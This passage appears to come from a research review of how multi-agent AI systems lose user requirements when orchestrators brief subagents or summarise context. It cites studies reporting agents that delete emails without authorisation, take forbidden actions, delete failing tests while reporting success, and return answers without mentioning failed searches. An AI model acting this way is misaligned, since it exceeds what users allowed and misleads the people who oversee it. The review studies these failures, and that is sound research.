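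Results also varied greatly between models. In the main experiment, DeepSeek V4 Pro without extended reasoning weakened 70.4% of its messages across all conditions. About a quarter of its runs were controls in which no weakening occurred, so it weakened nearly every message in the other conditions. GPT-5.4-mini weakened 22.7% of its messages and never took a forbidden action.

The researchers ran another 476 episodes on seven other configurations. GPT-5.4 without extended reasoning did best, weakening 2.9% of messages and taking no forbidden actions. GLM-4.5-Air weakened the largest share of messages, at 64.7%, and DeepSeek V4 Flash without reasoning had the highest rate of forbidden actions, at 50.0%.

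Extended reasoning did not reliably help. GPT-5.4 did worse with it, at 17.6% on both measures, though each configuration in this panel had only 68 runs. With reasoning, DeepSeek V4 Pro weakened slightly fewer messages but took more forbidden actions (58.3%, against 43.1% without it). Neither set of models included Claude or Gemini, so the results are a poor guide to how Claude Code's orchestrator would write a brief.

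### Summaries that nobody designed to weaken anything

In *Lost in Context Compaction*, Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026) tested whether a requirement survives when a harness replaces a long conversation with a summary, using an ordinary summarising prompt. They asked an agent running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight OpenAI model, to suggest emails to delete and to wait for their approval before acting. After about 100,000 tokens, the harness summarised the conversation. A scripted message then told the agent to continue but did not authorise any deletions.

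In 100 sessions, the agent deleted nothing before the summary. After it, the agent deleted emails without permission in 30 sessions. The summary omitted the instruction in 28 of those 30.

The instruction remained in 25 of the 100 summaries. The agent broke it in 2 of those 25 sessions and in 28 of the 75 where it was missing. Omission looks like a bigger problem here than softening, although a judge that only checks whether an instruction is present might accept a softened version.

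The researchers also repeated the instruction in the first message after the summary, but the agent still deleted emails in 13 of 100 sessions. In one session they describe, the summary had changed the task from suggesting deletions to deleting promotional and spam emails. If this happened often, the repeated instruction conflicted with a task description that already included the forbidden action. That would resemble plan assimilation, and it suggests that restoring a lost condition may not be enough if the rest of the message contradicts it.

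Firmer wording helped somewhat, but most instructions were still lost. In tests on longer tool-using conversations, Wang and colleagues put "This is an important constraint" before some instructions. The share that survived rose from 9.1% to 22.0% with one summarising prompt and from 24.4% to 38.3% with another.

In these sessions, an agent continued from a summary of its own conversation instead of delegating to a subagent. It was still in much the same position as a subagent working from a brief, because it could no longer see the user's original words.

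### The constraint-drift argument

In *Safe Multi-Agent Behavior Must Be Maintained, Not Merely Asserted*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) argue more broadly that restrictions can stop working during a run, which they call "constraint drift". A restriction may still appear in the first prompt and the final explanation but no longer govern the action that matters. Each agent can look compliant because it did what its own instructions allowed.

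They describe five forms, which can overlap:

- Memory drift: a summary or stored note changes the restriction. "Do not delete outside auth", a rule about one folder, becomes "clean up irrelevant files".
- Authority drift: permission grows as agents delegate. An agent allowed only to inspect files ends up editing a live configuration.
- Information-flow drift: private data passes through a message or tool call that nobody checks.
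- Accountability drift: the system records an action but not the evidence that anyone had authorised it.
- Utility-induced drift: an agent sacrifices a restriction to complete the task, for example by deleting a failing test and reporting success.

The first two most closely resemble a requirement lost in a brief. In the folder example, one agent could fairly summarize the job as "clean up irrelevant files", and another could carry out that instruction exactly. A reviewer who checked each agent against its own instructions would find nothing wrong.

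Li and colleagues propose keeping important restrictions outside the agents' messages. Software would store each rule with its scope, version and expiry date, and check every critical action against the current rules before allowing it. An agent that had received an outdated or incomplete brief could still propose a forbidden deletion, but the software would block it.

This works only if a program can decide whether an action breaks the rule. Li and colleagues accept that an instruction like "be careful with this data" may not be precise enough. A program can easily check a rule against deleting files outside one folder, but "official sources only" would need a list of official sites or a model to judge each source, and the model could be wrong.

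Their evidence is much narrower than their argument. They reused 4,979 traces from *AgentLeak* (El Yagoubi, Badu-Marfo and Al Mallah, 2026), a benchmark for privacy leaks in systems where a coordinator assigns work to other agents. The models included GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, which are now old. Private information that the task did not require appeared in 27.2% of final answers and 68.8% of the sets of messages between agents.

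Li and colleagues estimated how two kinds of filter would have changed the leak rates in these traces. A filter on the final answer would have cut the leak rate there to 2.9% but left the rate in internal messages at 68.8%. A filter that also covered messages and shared memory would have cut the rate of leaks between agents to 3.3%. This supports the claim that a run can violate a requirement in an earlier step even when its final answer does not.

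The leakage rates do not show that restrictions weaken as agents pass them on, because they count forbidden data in a message without establishing that an agent had a rule and then lost it. In an example from El Yagoubi and colleagues, a scheduling agent returned a clean appointment confirmation, but its message to a verification agent contained the patient's entire medical record. That message contained too much, which is nearly the opposite of leaving a requirement out. Li and colleagues say that the replay did not test delegated permissions or utility-induced drift. It also could not show how agents would have reacted to the missing text, because the filters ran on old recordings.

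Ma, Shukla and colleagues (2026), in *EAIR*, provide more direct evidence that individually acceptable actions can break a shared rule. They simulated a company in which five service agents, such as support, billing and retention, could each compensate the same customer. Each agent had its own approval limit, and company policy capped the total. In the failure they describe, each payment is within the issuing agent's limit, but the payments together exceed the cap, and the agents still complete the customer service task. Across their simulated workflows, they found that locally reasonable actions repeatedly broke company-wide rules.

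The cap applied to the agents' combined payments, so an agent that considered only its own payment would see no problem. The requirement wasn't simply missing from a brief, since the agents could look up both the policy and the customer's earlier payments. An orchestrator could produce the same failure even if every brief repeated the limit accurately. If a user allows €500 in total for a trip and the orchestrator copies "spend no more than €500" to three subagents, each can obey and the trip can still cost €1,500.

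## Audits of the briefs that orchestrators write

An audit checks whether briefs that orchestrators wrote during a job contain a particular requirement. In most of the experiments described so far, by contrast, researchers decided what kind of message the sender should write. *AppSci-Bench* (Srivastava, Kaur and colleagues, 2026) audited the briefs from 292 attempts to build a program, tracing one field name from the orchestrator's instructions, through every brief, to the finished code.

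### How the models built programs

The benchmark tests whether language models can build agents for a business. A model interviews a simulated business user, who gives a broad description of the job and reveals details only when asked. The model then produces a program, such as one that reviews commercial contracts against company policy. The benchmark runs the program on new data and scores the results. The researchers tested seven models on seven tasks, usually with six attempts, called builds, for each model and task.

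In the researchers' own harness, AppSciAgent, the orchestrator interviews the user and delegates the coding to a subagent. The orchestrator writes each brief in two free-text fields, `task` and `context`, and the subagent receives no other information from it. Every call starts a new conversation, but files from earlier calls remain in the workspace.

Under the harness's instructions, the orchestrator should write clear, specific task descriptions, include relevant context, and leave implementation details to the subagent. The instructions do not call for copying anything word for word, and an orchestrator could easily mistake an exact field name for an implementation detail.

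### A reviewer that never read the contract

When the benchmark sends a document to a finished program, it puts the encoded text in a field called `file_data`. The field name is in the orchestrator's system prompt from the start. A program that looks for the document under any other name won't find it.

In one build of the contract reviewer, the orchestrator, Claude Opus 4.8, wrote a brief that mentioned an optional list of files and added, "The document text is whatever is in the input", but left out the field name `file_data`. The subagent wrote code that looked for the text under `content`, then `data`, then `b64`. These guesses were sensible but wrong, so the finished program never read a contract.

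The program still scored 0.37 out of 1. It presumably got some contracts right by default, for example by reporting no violations where there were none. In another build of the same task, the orchestrator told the subagent to "base64-decode its file data" (base64 encodes files as text), and that program scored 0.50. Someone who saw only the two scores would probably conclude that the first program was slightly worse at reviewing contracts.

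A wrong field name can also cause an obvious failure. GPT-OSS-120B built a slide generator that expected documents under `filename` and `content`. The generator rejected all ten test requests in each of three trials. A developer would notice those rejections at once, whereas the contract reviewer accepted its input and returned an answer.

### Tracing one requirement through every brief

The researchers chose field names because a simple text search can find them. They first searched each program's code for `file_data`. If the name was missing, the program could not have read its attachments, so they counted the build as a failure. They then checked whether the orchestrator had the name and whether any of its briefs to the subagent contained it.

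This let them separate handoff loss from cases where the orchestrator never had the name. If the brief contained the name and the code was still wrong, they called it an implementation error, a category that includes subagents disobeying the brief.

They applied the same method to the fields that a program must include in its response, such as a true-or-false verdict on whether a contract complies with policy. The orchestrator had to get the field names from the user. Here, a build counted as a failure if the benchmark rejected at least half of its test cases for breaking the required format.

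Srivastava and colleagues describe their rate of handoff loss as a lower bound because the search ignores timing. Suppose the first brief omits `file_data`, the subagent writes the program, and a later brief about testing mentions the name. The audit counts this as an implementation error, even though the subagent didn't have the name when it wrote the code.

The audit also looks for a cause only after a program has failed, so a build does not count as a loss if the brief omitted the name but the subagent guessed it correctly. The orchestrators may therefore have omitted the name more often than the audit's count shows.

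The same method could work for some of the rental conditions. A search for "1 March 2026" would find most briefs that include the date but miss any that give it as "01/03/2026". "Official sources only" is harder to check because an orchestrator could write it as "use government websites", and a person or a model would have to judge whether the two mean the same thing. A text search could also miss softened wording of the kind Sun and colleagues tested.

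### How often the field name was lost

Handoff loss affected 29 of the 292 builds, or 9.9%. All 29 cases involved `file_data`, and four of the seven tasks had no attachments, so the builds for those tasks could not have lost it. Among the 126 builds that did need to read attachments, the rate was 23.0%. It also varied greatly between the three tasks:

| Task | Builds with handoff loss |
|---|---|
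| Contract review | 24 of 42 |
| Slides | 4 of 42 |
| Customer calls | 1 of 42 |

The researchers attribute the difference between contract review and customer calls to what the orchestrator had read. For customer calls, the task specification repeats the field name in an instruction to decode `file_data` and read the transcript. The specification for contract review has no section on the interface, so the name appears only in the general system prompt. The two tasks also differ in other ways, but the comparison suggests that an orchestrator is more likely to pass on a requirement that appears next to the task it applies to.

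The response fields failed for different reasons. In 19 of the 25 failures, the orchestrator never obtained the names, and the other 6 were implementation errors. None was a handoff loss, possibly because an answer the orchestrator has just received from the user is harder to overlook than a line in its standing instructions, though the audit did not test this.

All seven models in the benchmark failed to obtain some of the requirements. Claude Opus 5 did best, but it drew out only 65% of the relevant information from the simulated user, compared with 83% for people attempting the same tasks. A separate test removed the simulated user and put the full specification in the task description. Scores for Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 rose by 6.8 to 19.8 percentage points across four comparisons, although the researchers did not check whether these gains exceeded the normal variation between builds.

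The effect of the lost field name on scores is less clear. Contract reviewers affected by handoff loss scored 0.18 on average, and the rest scored 0.44. But the models that lost the name most often, Claude Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, also built poor programs for tasks without attachments, so some of the gap reflects which models were in each group. The two Opus 4.8 builds described above, which scored 0.37 and 0.50, are a fairer comparison but a very small sample.

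### Results by model

For each model, 18 builds needed to read attachments. The researchers also ran the two Opus models in Claude Code and GPT-5.5 in Codex, the harnesses made by the models' own developers.

| Orchestrator model | Handoff loss | Name passed on, but program still failed | Attachment failures in own harness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0 of 18 | 1 | 0 of 18 |
| Kimi K3 | 0 of 18 | 0 | not tested |
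| Claude Opus 4.8 | 4 of 18 | 1 | 0 of 18 |
| GPT-5.5 | 4 of 18 | 0 | 0 of 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 6 of 18 | 0 | not tested |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 7 of 18 | 0 | not tested |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 8 of 18 | 0 | not tested |

Across all seven models, 31 programs failed to read their attachments, 29 of them because of handoff loss. When a brief included the field name, the subagent nearly always used it.

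The results from Claude Code and Codex show that Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 could handle the field name. In those harnesses, the agent that writes the code can read the interface from a file instead of relying on another agent to retype it. They differ from the researchers' setup in two ways, since the specification is in a file and there is no separate coding subagent. Srivastava and colleagues plan to give AppSciAgent's subagent the same kind of file, which would show whether the file alone is enough.

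They also argue that their harness, AppSciAgent, is not solely to blame, because a harness that made the loss unavoidable would have caused it in every build. This is true, but AppSciAgent still made the loss possible by requiring the orchestrator to retype the name, which some models sometimes left out.

### Whether strong models are immune

Srivastava and colleagues conclude that strong models are "largely immune" to this problem. Stronger models did tend to lose the field less often. Opus 5, the best model on the benchmark, never lost it, while Haiku 4.5 and GPT-OSS-120B, which both scored zero overall, lost it in 15 of 36 builds. The researchers suspect that weaker models are worse at keeping track of details over a long task.

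The trend has exceptions. Opus 4.8 outscored Kimi K3 on the benchmark overall, but it lost the field in four builds, while Kimi K3 never lost it.

The samples are also small. If Opus 5 and Opus 4.8 were equally prone to losing the field, all four losses would fall on the same model by chance about one time in ten. Most losses happened in contract review, where each model had only six builds. A model that loses the field in a third of these builds on average would still have about a 9% chance of completing six without a loss.

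In one Opus 5 build, a brief contained the name but the program failed to use it. The audit counts this as an implementation error, but if the name arrived only after the subagent had written the code, it was a late handoff. Opus 5 could therefore have had one loss instead of zero.

A more serious limit is that the audit's figures for handoff loss are based on one field name. An exact name is among the easiest requirements to pass on, since the orchestrator only has to copy it. The researchers say that orchestrators also failed to pass on domain rules, answers from the user and test conditions, but that most of these losses were hard to measure. In a task about customer records, for example, the orchestrator had to ask how to break ties between categories. If it left the rule out of its brief, the program would still run and answer every question, but some answers would be wrong.

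The researchers' broader analysis of failed builds covers requirements like this but doesn't identify which were lost in a handoff. One category covers requirements that the builder obtained but that are missing from the program or implemented wrongly. Like MAST's label for disobeying the task specification, it includes both handoff loss and disobedience.

The audit therefore supports only the narrower conclusion that the best models were good at passing on one exact technical detail. It doesn't show how often they would pass on a user's preference, a prohibition or a condition from early in a long conversation.

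### Scoring who gets which subtask

Other benchmarks score delegation more broadly. *MS-Eval* (Ding, Wang and colleagues, 2026) compares an orchestrator's choices with a plan written in advance for each of 166 office-style tasks, such as collecting data from a university's course system and turning it into a spreadsheet and slides. Each plan specifies whether the orchestrator should delegate, when, to what type of subagent, and for which subtask. The researchers judged that 89 of the tasks needed subagents and 77 did not.

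Two of their measures concern whether the orchestrator delegates at all: the share of the 89 tasks in which it should have used subagents but did not, and the share of the 77 tasks in which it used them unnecessarily.

A third measure compares the subagents it created with those in the plan. A language model reads each subtask and labels its function, for example "excel" for making a spreadsheet or "email" for sending a message. A program then pairs subagents in the run with planned ones that have the same function. In simplified form:

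- precision = matched subagents / subagents created
- recall = matched subagents / subagents planned
- F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

The actual calculation first combines subagents that share a subtask, so an orchestrator doesn't lose points for splitting the same work among more subagents.

If the plan has three subagents and the orchestrator creates four, of which two match, precision is 50%, recall is 67% and F1 is 57%. These were the results when the orchestrators could choose from a set of specialised subagents:

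| Orchestrator model | Needed delegation but did not delegate | Delegated unnecessarily | Match with the plan (F1) |
|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-5.3 | 8.9% | 64.9% | 51.1% |
| Qwen 3.8 Max | 15.7% | 59.7% | 47.6% |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | 16.8% | 57.1% | 47.4% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.8% | 93.5% | 41.0% |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | 26.9% | 50.6% | 37.0% |
| Kimi K3 | 50.5% | 16.8% | 34.1% |
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 39.3% | 29.8% | 31.4% |
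| MiniMax M3 | 79.7% | 9.0% | 15.5% |

GPT-5.6 Sol delegated almost everything, while MiniMax M3 delegated almost nothing. GLM-5.3 matched the plans best and also came first on the benchmark's overall index, which multiplies F1 by an average of the system's success, speed and cost relative to a single agent's.

None of these scores depends on whether the brief contained the user's requirements. If the plan was to run one web search per city, the three one-line rental briefs would match it perfectly, because each is for the right kind of work, and adding the four missing conditions would not raise the score.

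The benchmark also checks whether each task succeeded, so a missing requirement could lower the success rate without affecting F1. One result suggests that matching the plan is not enough. When the researchers gave DeepSeek V4 Flash the plans and told it to follow them, its F1 rose to 92.5%, but it succeeded on the tasks it delegated about as often as a single agent did. Lost requirements could be one reason, but so could many other problems.

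Ding and colleagues also sorted the cases in which delegation did harm or didn't help. Their label closest to a lost requirement is "misdirected delegation", which covers subtasks that don't match what the task requires. The label combines drift from the specification with using the wrong tool, choosing a subagent that can't do the job, and arranging the agents badly, so even a full count of it would not show how often a brief left something out.

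In their best example of lost information, GPT-5.6 Sol had to prepare a spreadsheet and an email about the workload of teaching assistants. A subagent analysing the data stopped after a few steps and returned an incomplete summary. The subagents that made the final documents relied on that summary, and the task failed. A single agent had completed the same task in about half as many steps.

Such failures were common in tasks that a single agent solved but the delegating system did not. Failed, corrupted or unchecked output passed between agents accounted for 33 of 45 of these tasks with GPT-5.6 Sol and 14 of 22 with Claude Sonnet 5. This category covers any bad output, so the figures don't measure how many reports left out a requirement. Still, they suggest that an audit should cover what subagents send back as well as what orchestrators send out.

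### Scoring the quality of a brief

*SwarmBench* (Gao, Jin and colleagues, 2026) comes closer to judging the brief itself. Its 400 examples cover eight tasks, including mathematics, web research and finding the cause of a software fault. The orchestrator may not use tools or answer the question itself. It must create subagents, give each one a role, a model and a set of tools, and combine their results.

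A language model then reads the trace and gives the orchestrator three scores from 0 to 100, for splitting the task, creating and briefing subagents, and combining the results. To score high on briefing, the orchestrator should give each subagent a specific and necessary role, a model suited to the work, and a subtask that is "concrete, bounded, and actionable". The judge deducts points for vague roles, overlapping work, and overly broad subtasks.

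The brief "Find the rental rules and fines in Lisbon" is concrete, bounded and actionable, but it omits the user's four conditions. A judge might notice the omission because it can read the trace, but its instructions do not include checking for it. The instructions for judging the merge have a similar gap. An orchestrator gets credit for comparing subagents' reports with one another and resolving disagreements, but there is no criterion for comparing the result with the user's request.

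To test the judge model, a person scored 50 runs of each task on the same three aspects. For briefing, the correlation between the person's scores and the judge model's was 0.77, where 1 would be a perfect linear relationship. This is fairly strong evidence that the model can stand in for a person applying these criteria, but it can't show that the criteria cover the user's requirements.

GPT-5.4 had the strongest and most consistent scores from the judge, followed by Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Qwen3.5 397B. Combining results was generally the weakest of the three skills. GPT-5.4 also did best on the tasks themselves, averaging 50.5 out of 100. Sonnet 4.6 averaged 43.5, Qwen3.5 397B 40.6, Kimi K2.5 32.8 and the much smaller Qwen3 30B 25.2. Most of these models now have successors.

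One of the eight tasks would suit the kind of audit Srivastava and colleagues carried out. The orchestrator has to organise the download of about 11 files, choose the correct versions from among drafts, duplicates and outdated copies, and have each one saved in a specified place. GPT-5.4 scored 87.8 on this task and Qwen3 30B scored 21.7. Gao and colleagues count a file as correct only if its contents and location are both right, so the score reflects whether the system met these requirements, but not whether a file was misplaced because the brief omitted the folder or because a subagent ignored it. The folder's name is an exact piece of text, so an auditor could find out by searching the briefs for it.

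## Comparisons of delegating systems with single agents

Researchers give the same tasks to a single agent and to a delegating system to find out whether the same model would do better working alone. An audit can't show this, though it can find requirements that an orchestrator left out of a brief. *Lost in Delegation* (Stojanovska, Kirsten and colleagues, 2026) makes this comparison for web research, for which developers often recommend subagents, and then uses the traces to look for why delegation helped or hurt.

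### The same questions with and without subagents

Each task required finding several facts of the same kind. The four sets of tasks covered the release years of five books, the ages at which Nobel laureates received their prize, economic growth in four countries, and the launch years of four products that had won a design award. No fact depended on another, so an orchestrator could give each one to a different subagent.

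The researchers ran every task in four ways:

- No search: the model answered from memory.
- Single agent: the model searched the web and opened pages itself.
- Forced delegation: an orchestrator with no search tool had to give each item to a subagent that had one.
- Optional delegation: the orchestrator could answer items it knew and delegate the rest.

The orchestrator and its subagents ran on the same model, which was Claude Sonnet 4.5, GPT-5, gpt-oss-120b or Qwen3-30B. Each subagent started with a fresh context, saw only its brief, and returned only a final answer. All four models date from 2025, so newer ones may behave differently.

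Half of the comparisons used facts from before the models' knowledge cutoff, the point at which their training data ends, and half used facts from after it. A model may remember the release year of a 2016 novel, but it has to look up a 2026 one. Average accuracy across the models and datasets was:

| Setup | Facts from before the cutoff | Facts from after the cutoff |
|---|---|---|
| No search | 0.53 | 0.01 |
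| Single agent | 0.77 | 0.75 |
| Optional delegation | 0.74 | 0.64 |
| Forced delegation | 0.77 | 0.66 |

Delegation made little difference to accuracy on older facts but lowered it by about ten percentage points on newer ones. Optional delegation did worse than a single agent in 22 of the 32 combinations of model, dataset and period, better in 7 and the same in 3. Forced delegation did worse in 21, better in 10 and the same in 1.

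These counts treat a one-point difference the same as a fifty-point one, and some of the comparisons used as few as 12 prompts. But the largest losses are too big to be chance. On recent economic growth, GPT-5 got 89% right as a single agent, 43% with optional delegation and 35% with forced delegation.

Delegation helped in some cases. Qwen3-30B did better with forced delegation in six of its eight comparisons, gaining up to 25 points on recent products. Claude Sonnet 4.5 improved on older products from 73% to 83% with optional delegation and to 89% with forced delegation. It also gained five points on recent economic growth with either kind of delegation.

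Letting the orchestrator choose when to delegate did not prevent the losses. When delegation was optional, orchestrators answered 21% of items from memory, sometimes wrongly. For example, gpt-oss-120b gave 2021 from memory as the publication year of *The Room on Rue Amélie*. When it had to delegate the question, it got the correct year, 2018.

### Briefs that changed the question

One task included *The Night We Met*, a 2026 novel by Abby Jimenez. GPT-5, whose training ended before the book came out, instructed a subagent to find out when Lord Huron released the song "The Night We Met". The subagent returned "2015", the song's release year instead of the book's.

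Another task included Kathryn Stockett's 2026 novel *The Calamity Club*. GPT-5 asked the subagent for the year of "the most notable film or short film" with that title. The subagent came across the novel three times in its search results but guessed 1913, and the orchestrator used that answer.

These briefs included the book's title but added details that led the subagent to look for a different work. An auditor who checked only for the title would miss the error. Cursor's main agent made a similar mistake when it added that a user had authorised commits and pushes.

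The examples don't fit the definition of handoff loss neatly, because the user may never have stated the requirement. In the paper's sample prompt, the user asks for the "release year" of each title on a list without mentioning that the titles are books. The orchestrator had all five titles, which together might have suggested what they had in common. The subagent received only one title, with a wrong description attached. Given the title alone, the question would have been ambiguous, but the subagent would have had a fair chance of finding the novel.

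Stojanovska and colleagues had a language model compare each brief about a book with the user's request to find added details. When forced to delegate, GPT-5 added the type of work, such as "novel" or "song", to up to 98% of its briefs about older books. These additions were correct 93% of the time for older books but only 6% of the time for 2026 books. The researchers checked a different automatic judge against human annotators but report no such check for the model that compared the briefs.

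Single agents also added details to their search queries, though less often. When GPT-5 worked alone, 63% of the details it added for 2026 books were correct. A single agent that guesses wrong can check its guess against the search results and the user's original list, whereas a subagent has only the brief and so has less reason to doubt the details in it.

The instructions may have contributed to the problem. The researchers told orchestrators to make each subtask "self-contained", which is sensible when a subagent has no other context, but an orchestrator that doesn't recognise a title may guess in order to comply. The single agent had no such instruction, and the researchers didn't test the orchestrators without it.

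Banning orchestrators from adding details could also do harm. In another task, an orchestrator correctly named Kristen Ashley as the author of *Sebring*, which helped the subagent find the right book. A useful rule would require the orchestrator to separate reliable details from guesses, and the results for 2026 books suggest that GPT-5 was poor at this.

### Failed searches that subagents did not report

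Subagents sometimes returned an answer without mentioning that a page had been unavailable. In one task about economic growth, the orchestrator told a subagent to use the World Bank's website, which blocked automated visits. The subagent didn't report this, so the orchestrator kept sending requests that failed for the same reason. A single agent would have seen the error itself and could have tried another source.

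When a website blocked a page, single agents answered about 73% of items correctly, compared with 54% for systems with forced delegation and 52% for those with optional delegation. When a page opened but had no readable content, the figures were 60%, 50% and 45%, respectively.

These gaps don't measure the effect of unreported failures alone. The three setups ran into blocked pages on different items, and some items are harder than others. The limits on page visits may also have affected the results. For a task with five books, a single agent could open 15 pages and divide them among the books, but each subagent could open only three. After two blocked pages, a subagent had one attempt left. The orchestrator could start another subagent, but the new one would have no record of the failed pages unless the orchestrator provided one.

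The researchers tested a direct remedy by telling subagents to report any page they couldn't open, with its address. They tried this on economic growth with two models:

| Model and setup | Accuracy without the instruction | With it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5, optional delegation | 0.43 | 0.51 |
| GPT-5, forced delegation | 0.35 | 0.44 |
| gpt-oss-120b, optional delegation | 0.70 | 0.62 |
| gpt-oss-120b, forced delegation | 0.73 | 0.64 |

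GPT-5 closed about a sixth of the gap to its single-agent score of 0.89, while gpt-oss-120b got worse. Unreported failures may therefore explain only a small part of GPT-5's losses on this task, or the orchestrator may have received the reports but been unable to use them.

### Answers that orchestrators did not accept

Sometimes a subagent found the right answer and the orchestrator overruled it. For example, a subagent running on gpt-oss-120b correctly reported that *A Gathering of Shadows* came out in 2016, but the orchestrator incorrectly recalled the year as 2022 and concluded that the subagent was wrong.

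Orchestrators questioned or rejected only 0.2% to 0.3% of correct answers. Much more often, they immediately delegated the same question again, after 6.4% of correct answers about older facts and 8.8% of those about newer ones. GPT-5 did this most, repeating up to 54% of its subtasks on older economic data.

Asking twice is sometimes useful because an orchestrator that receives only "2016" can't tell where the answer came from, as with the letting agency's fines in the rental example. A second answer may be the only check available.

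Agents also repeated searches in slightly different words, such as "Turkey real GDP growth 2025" followed by "2025 real GDP growth Turkey". Such repeats made up 11% of consecutive searches with delegation and 7% without it, and GPT-5 accounted for most of the difference. In tests on the book questions, when the researchers told agents not to repeat themselves, Qwen3-30B's rate fell from 19.4% to 17.7%, but GPT-5's rose from 4.4% to 6.6%.

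Stojanovska and colleagues conclude that simple rules probably won't be enough. For example, an orchestrator told always to trust its subagents would have accepted 2016, but would also accept their mistakes. They note that passing on each subagent's full trace could prevent information loss, but would give up the shorter context that was a main reason to delegate.

### How the effect depends on the task

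*Towards a Science of Scaling Agent Systems* (Kim, Gu and colleagues, 2025) compared single agents with four multi-agent designs, using nine models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic and six benchmarks that together cover more than looking up independent facts. The "centralized" design follows the delegation cycle. "Independent" agents work separately, and the system simply joins their outputs. "Decentralized" agents discuss the task, and a "hybrid" system has an orchestrator and some discussion between agents.

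The centralized design produced very different results on different benchmarks:

| Benchmark | Type of work | Single-agent success | Relative change with an orchestrator |
|---|---|---|---|
| Finance Agent | Financial analysis | 34.9% | +80.8% |
| BrowseComp-Plus | Web research | 31.8% | +0.2% |
| Workbench | Office tasks | 62.9% | −1.2% |
| SWE-bench Verified | Repairing software | 52.2% | −3.1% |
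| Terminal-Bench | Command-line tasks | 34.4% | −19.2% |
| PlanCraft | Planning in the game Minecraft | 56.8% | −50.3% |

The changes are relative, so +80.8% means that success on Finance Agent rose from 34.9% to 63.1%. The average change across all four designs and six benchmarks was −0.3%, despite the large gain in finance and the large loss in planning.

Judging from the traces, these two tasks probably differed so much because only the finance task could be usefully divided. One subagent could study news and regulation, another could read company filings, and a third could assess the effects on operations. None of them needed the others' findings to begin. In PlanCraft, a single agent made a stone wall by looking up the recipe, placing the materials, and crafting the wall. The orchestrator assigned the recipe, the inventory and the crafting to separate agents, although only the last one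 had anything useful to do.

This supports Anthropic and Cognition's view that delegation suits work with separable parts. It also limits what anyone can learn about lost requirements from a failed PlanCraft run, because an orchestrator that splits a three-step job among three agents can fail even if every brief is perfect.

Kim and colleagues also suggest, as a rule of thumb, that adding agents is unlikely to help once a single agent succeeds on more than about 45% of tasks, because there is less room for improvement but coordination still adds overhead. The rule was correct for 94% of 16 combinations of model and benchmark. A lower score doesn't guarantee that an orchestrator will help, though. Single agents solved 34.4% of Terminal-Bench tasks on average, well below the threshold, but the centralized design did worse.

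The statistical evidence for the threshold is fairly weak. The estimate representing diminishing returns from extra agents was no longer significant once the analysis accounted for similarity between results on the same benchmark. This adjustment matters because there are only six benchmarks. In its abstract, the later journal version, *Capable language models can outgrow the benefits of collaboration* (2026), calls the threshold a practical selection rule rather than a universal principle.

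The rule fits some of the *Lost in Delegation* results. Three of Qwen3-30B's six gains with forced delegation came on question sets where it got less than 40% right alone. GPT-5 had the highest single-agent scores and the largest losses on newer facts. But Qwen3-30B also improved on older Nobel questions, where it already got 82% right.

### What "17 times" the errors means

Kim and colleagues report that independent agents "amplify" errors 17.2 times, compared with 4.4 times for a system with an orchestrator. The paper measures amplification in two ways, and these figures come from the measure that doesn't count failed tasks, so they don't show that delegation makes a system fail four times as many tasks.

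The first measure is the share of tasks a multi-agent system fails divided by the share a single agent fails:

task-level amplification = multi-agent error rate / single-agent error rate

The paper reports error rates for multi-agent systems of about 1.1 to 1.3 times those of single agents. The ratio calculated from its overall success rates is lower for the centralized design. Single agents succeeded on 46.6% of tasks and centralized systems on 46.3%, so their error rates were 53.4% and 53.7%, a ratio of 1.01. For independent agents, which succeeded on 37.0%, the ratio was 1.18.

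The figures of 4.4 and 17.2 are "trace-level" estimates of how much extra computation coordination failures cause, based on the tokens in the traces. In the paper's statistical model, this measure did not significantly predict performance by itself once the model controlled for other features of coordination. The figures are some evidence that an orchestrator catches errors that would otherwise spread, but they don't mean that users of a delegating system will see four times as many wrong answers.

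The paper also has a category, "context omission", that sounds close to handoff loss. It covers failures to use earlier information, such as entities or relationships, that the current step requires. The rate was between 15.8% and 25.2% for single agents and 8.3% with an orchestrator. Kim and colleagues attribute the lower rate to the orchestrator's work in combining results.

This may not show that delegation protects requirements, because the category covers information that an agent fails to use, whatever the reason. In the rental example, a subagent that never received the date could not refer back to it, so an annotator who judged the subagent against its own context would probably find no omission. It's also unclear how much the subagents in this study depended on briefs. The paper's formal definition starts each agent's history with "the initial task specification", and if this means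 the user's whole task, the subagents had information that subagents in many products would not receive.

### Which models can delegate

Some evidence suggests that the ability to delegate varies greatly between models. Sayed Ali, Novik and colleagues (2026), in *The Harness Effect*, tested six models in a harness made by Writer, a company that sells AI agents to businesses. They scored how well each model completed tasks that required it to start subagents and merge their results:

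| Model | Score on delegation tasks |
|---|---|
| Palmyra X6 | 0.86 |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 0.85 |
| Gemini 3.1 | 0.70 |
| GLM 5.1 | 0.58 |
| Gemini Flash 3.5 | 0.45 |
| Qwen 3.6 | 0.42 |

The researchers disclose that they all work for Writer, which makes both the harness and the top-scoring model, Palmyra X6. The evaluation had only 22 tasks across nine areas, and language models judged the results, so Palmyra X6's narrow lead over Sonnet 4.6 means little. The gap between the top and bottom of the table is more informative, and it matches the pattern in AppSci-Bench, where weaker models lost the field name more often.

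The scores don't show whether delegation was a good idea for any of the models. Writer's earlier harness couldn't delegate, so the delegation tasks have no baseline. On the other tasks, the new harness scored 0.81 and the old one 0.78, which Sayed Ali and colleagues treat as no real difference. That comparison can't isolate the effect of delegation either, because the new harness also changed how the models called tools and how long conversations were shortened.

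A strong orchestrator may also matter less than strong subagents. Kim and colleagues paired stronger and weaker models from the same developer on BrowseComp-Plus. For all three developers, a weak orchestrator with strong subagents did better than a strong orchestrator with weak subagents. This suggests that search skill limited performance on this benchmark more than brief-writing did. That might not be true of tasks with many conditions to pass on, which they didn't test.

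In *DecisionBench*, Gao, Wang and colleagues (2026) studied delegation among 11 models available in April 2026. An orchestrator could send a subtask to any of the other models, which saw only the text of the subtask and their own standing instructions. Orchestrators that knew only the models' names sent 14.2% of their subtasks to the model with the best record for the relevant skill. When orchestrators could look up each model's record, this share rose to 29.5%, but overall success barely changed.

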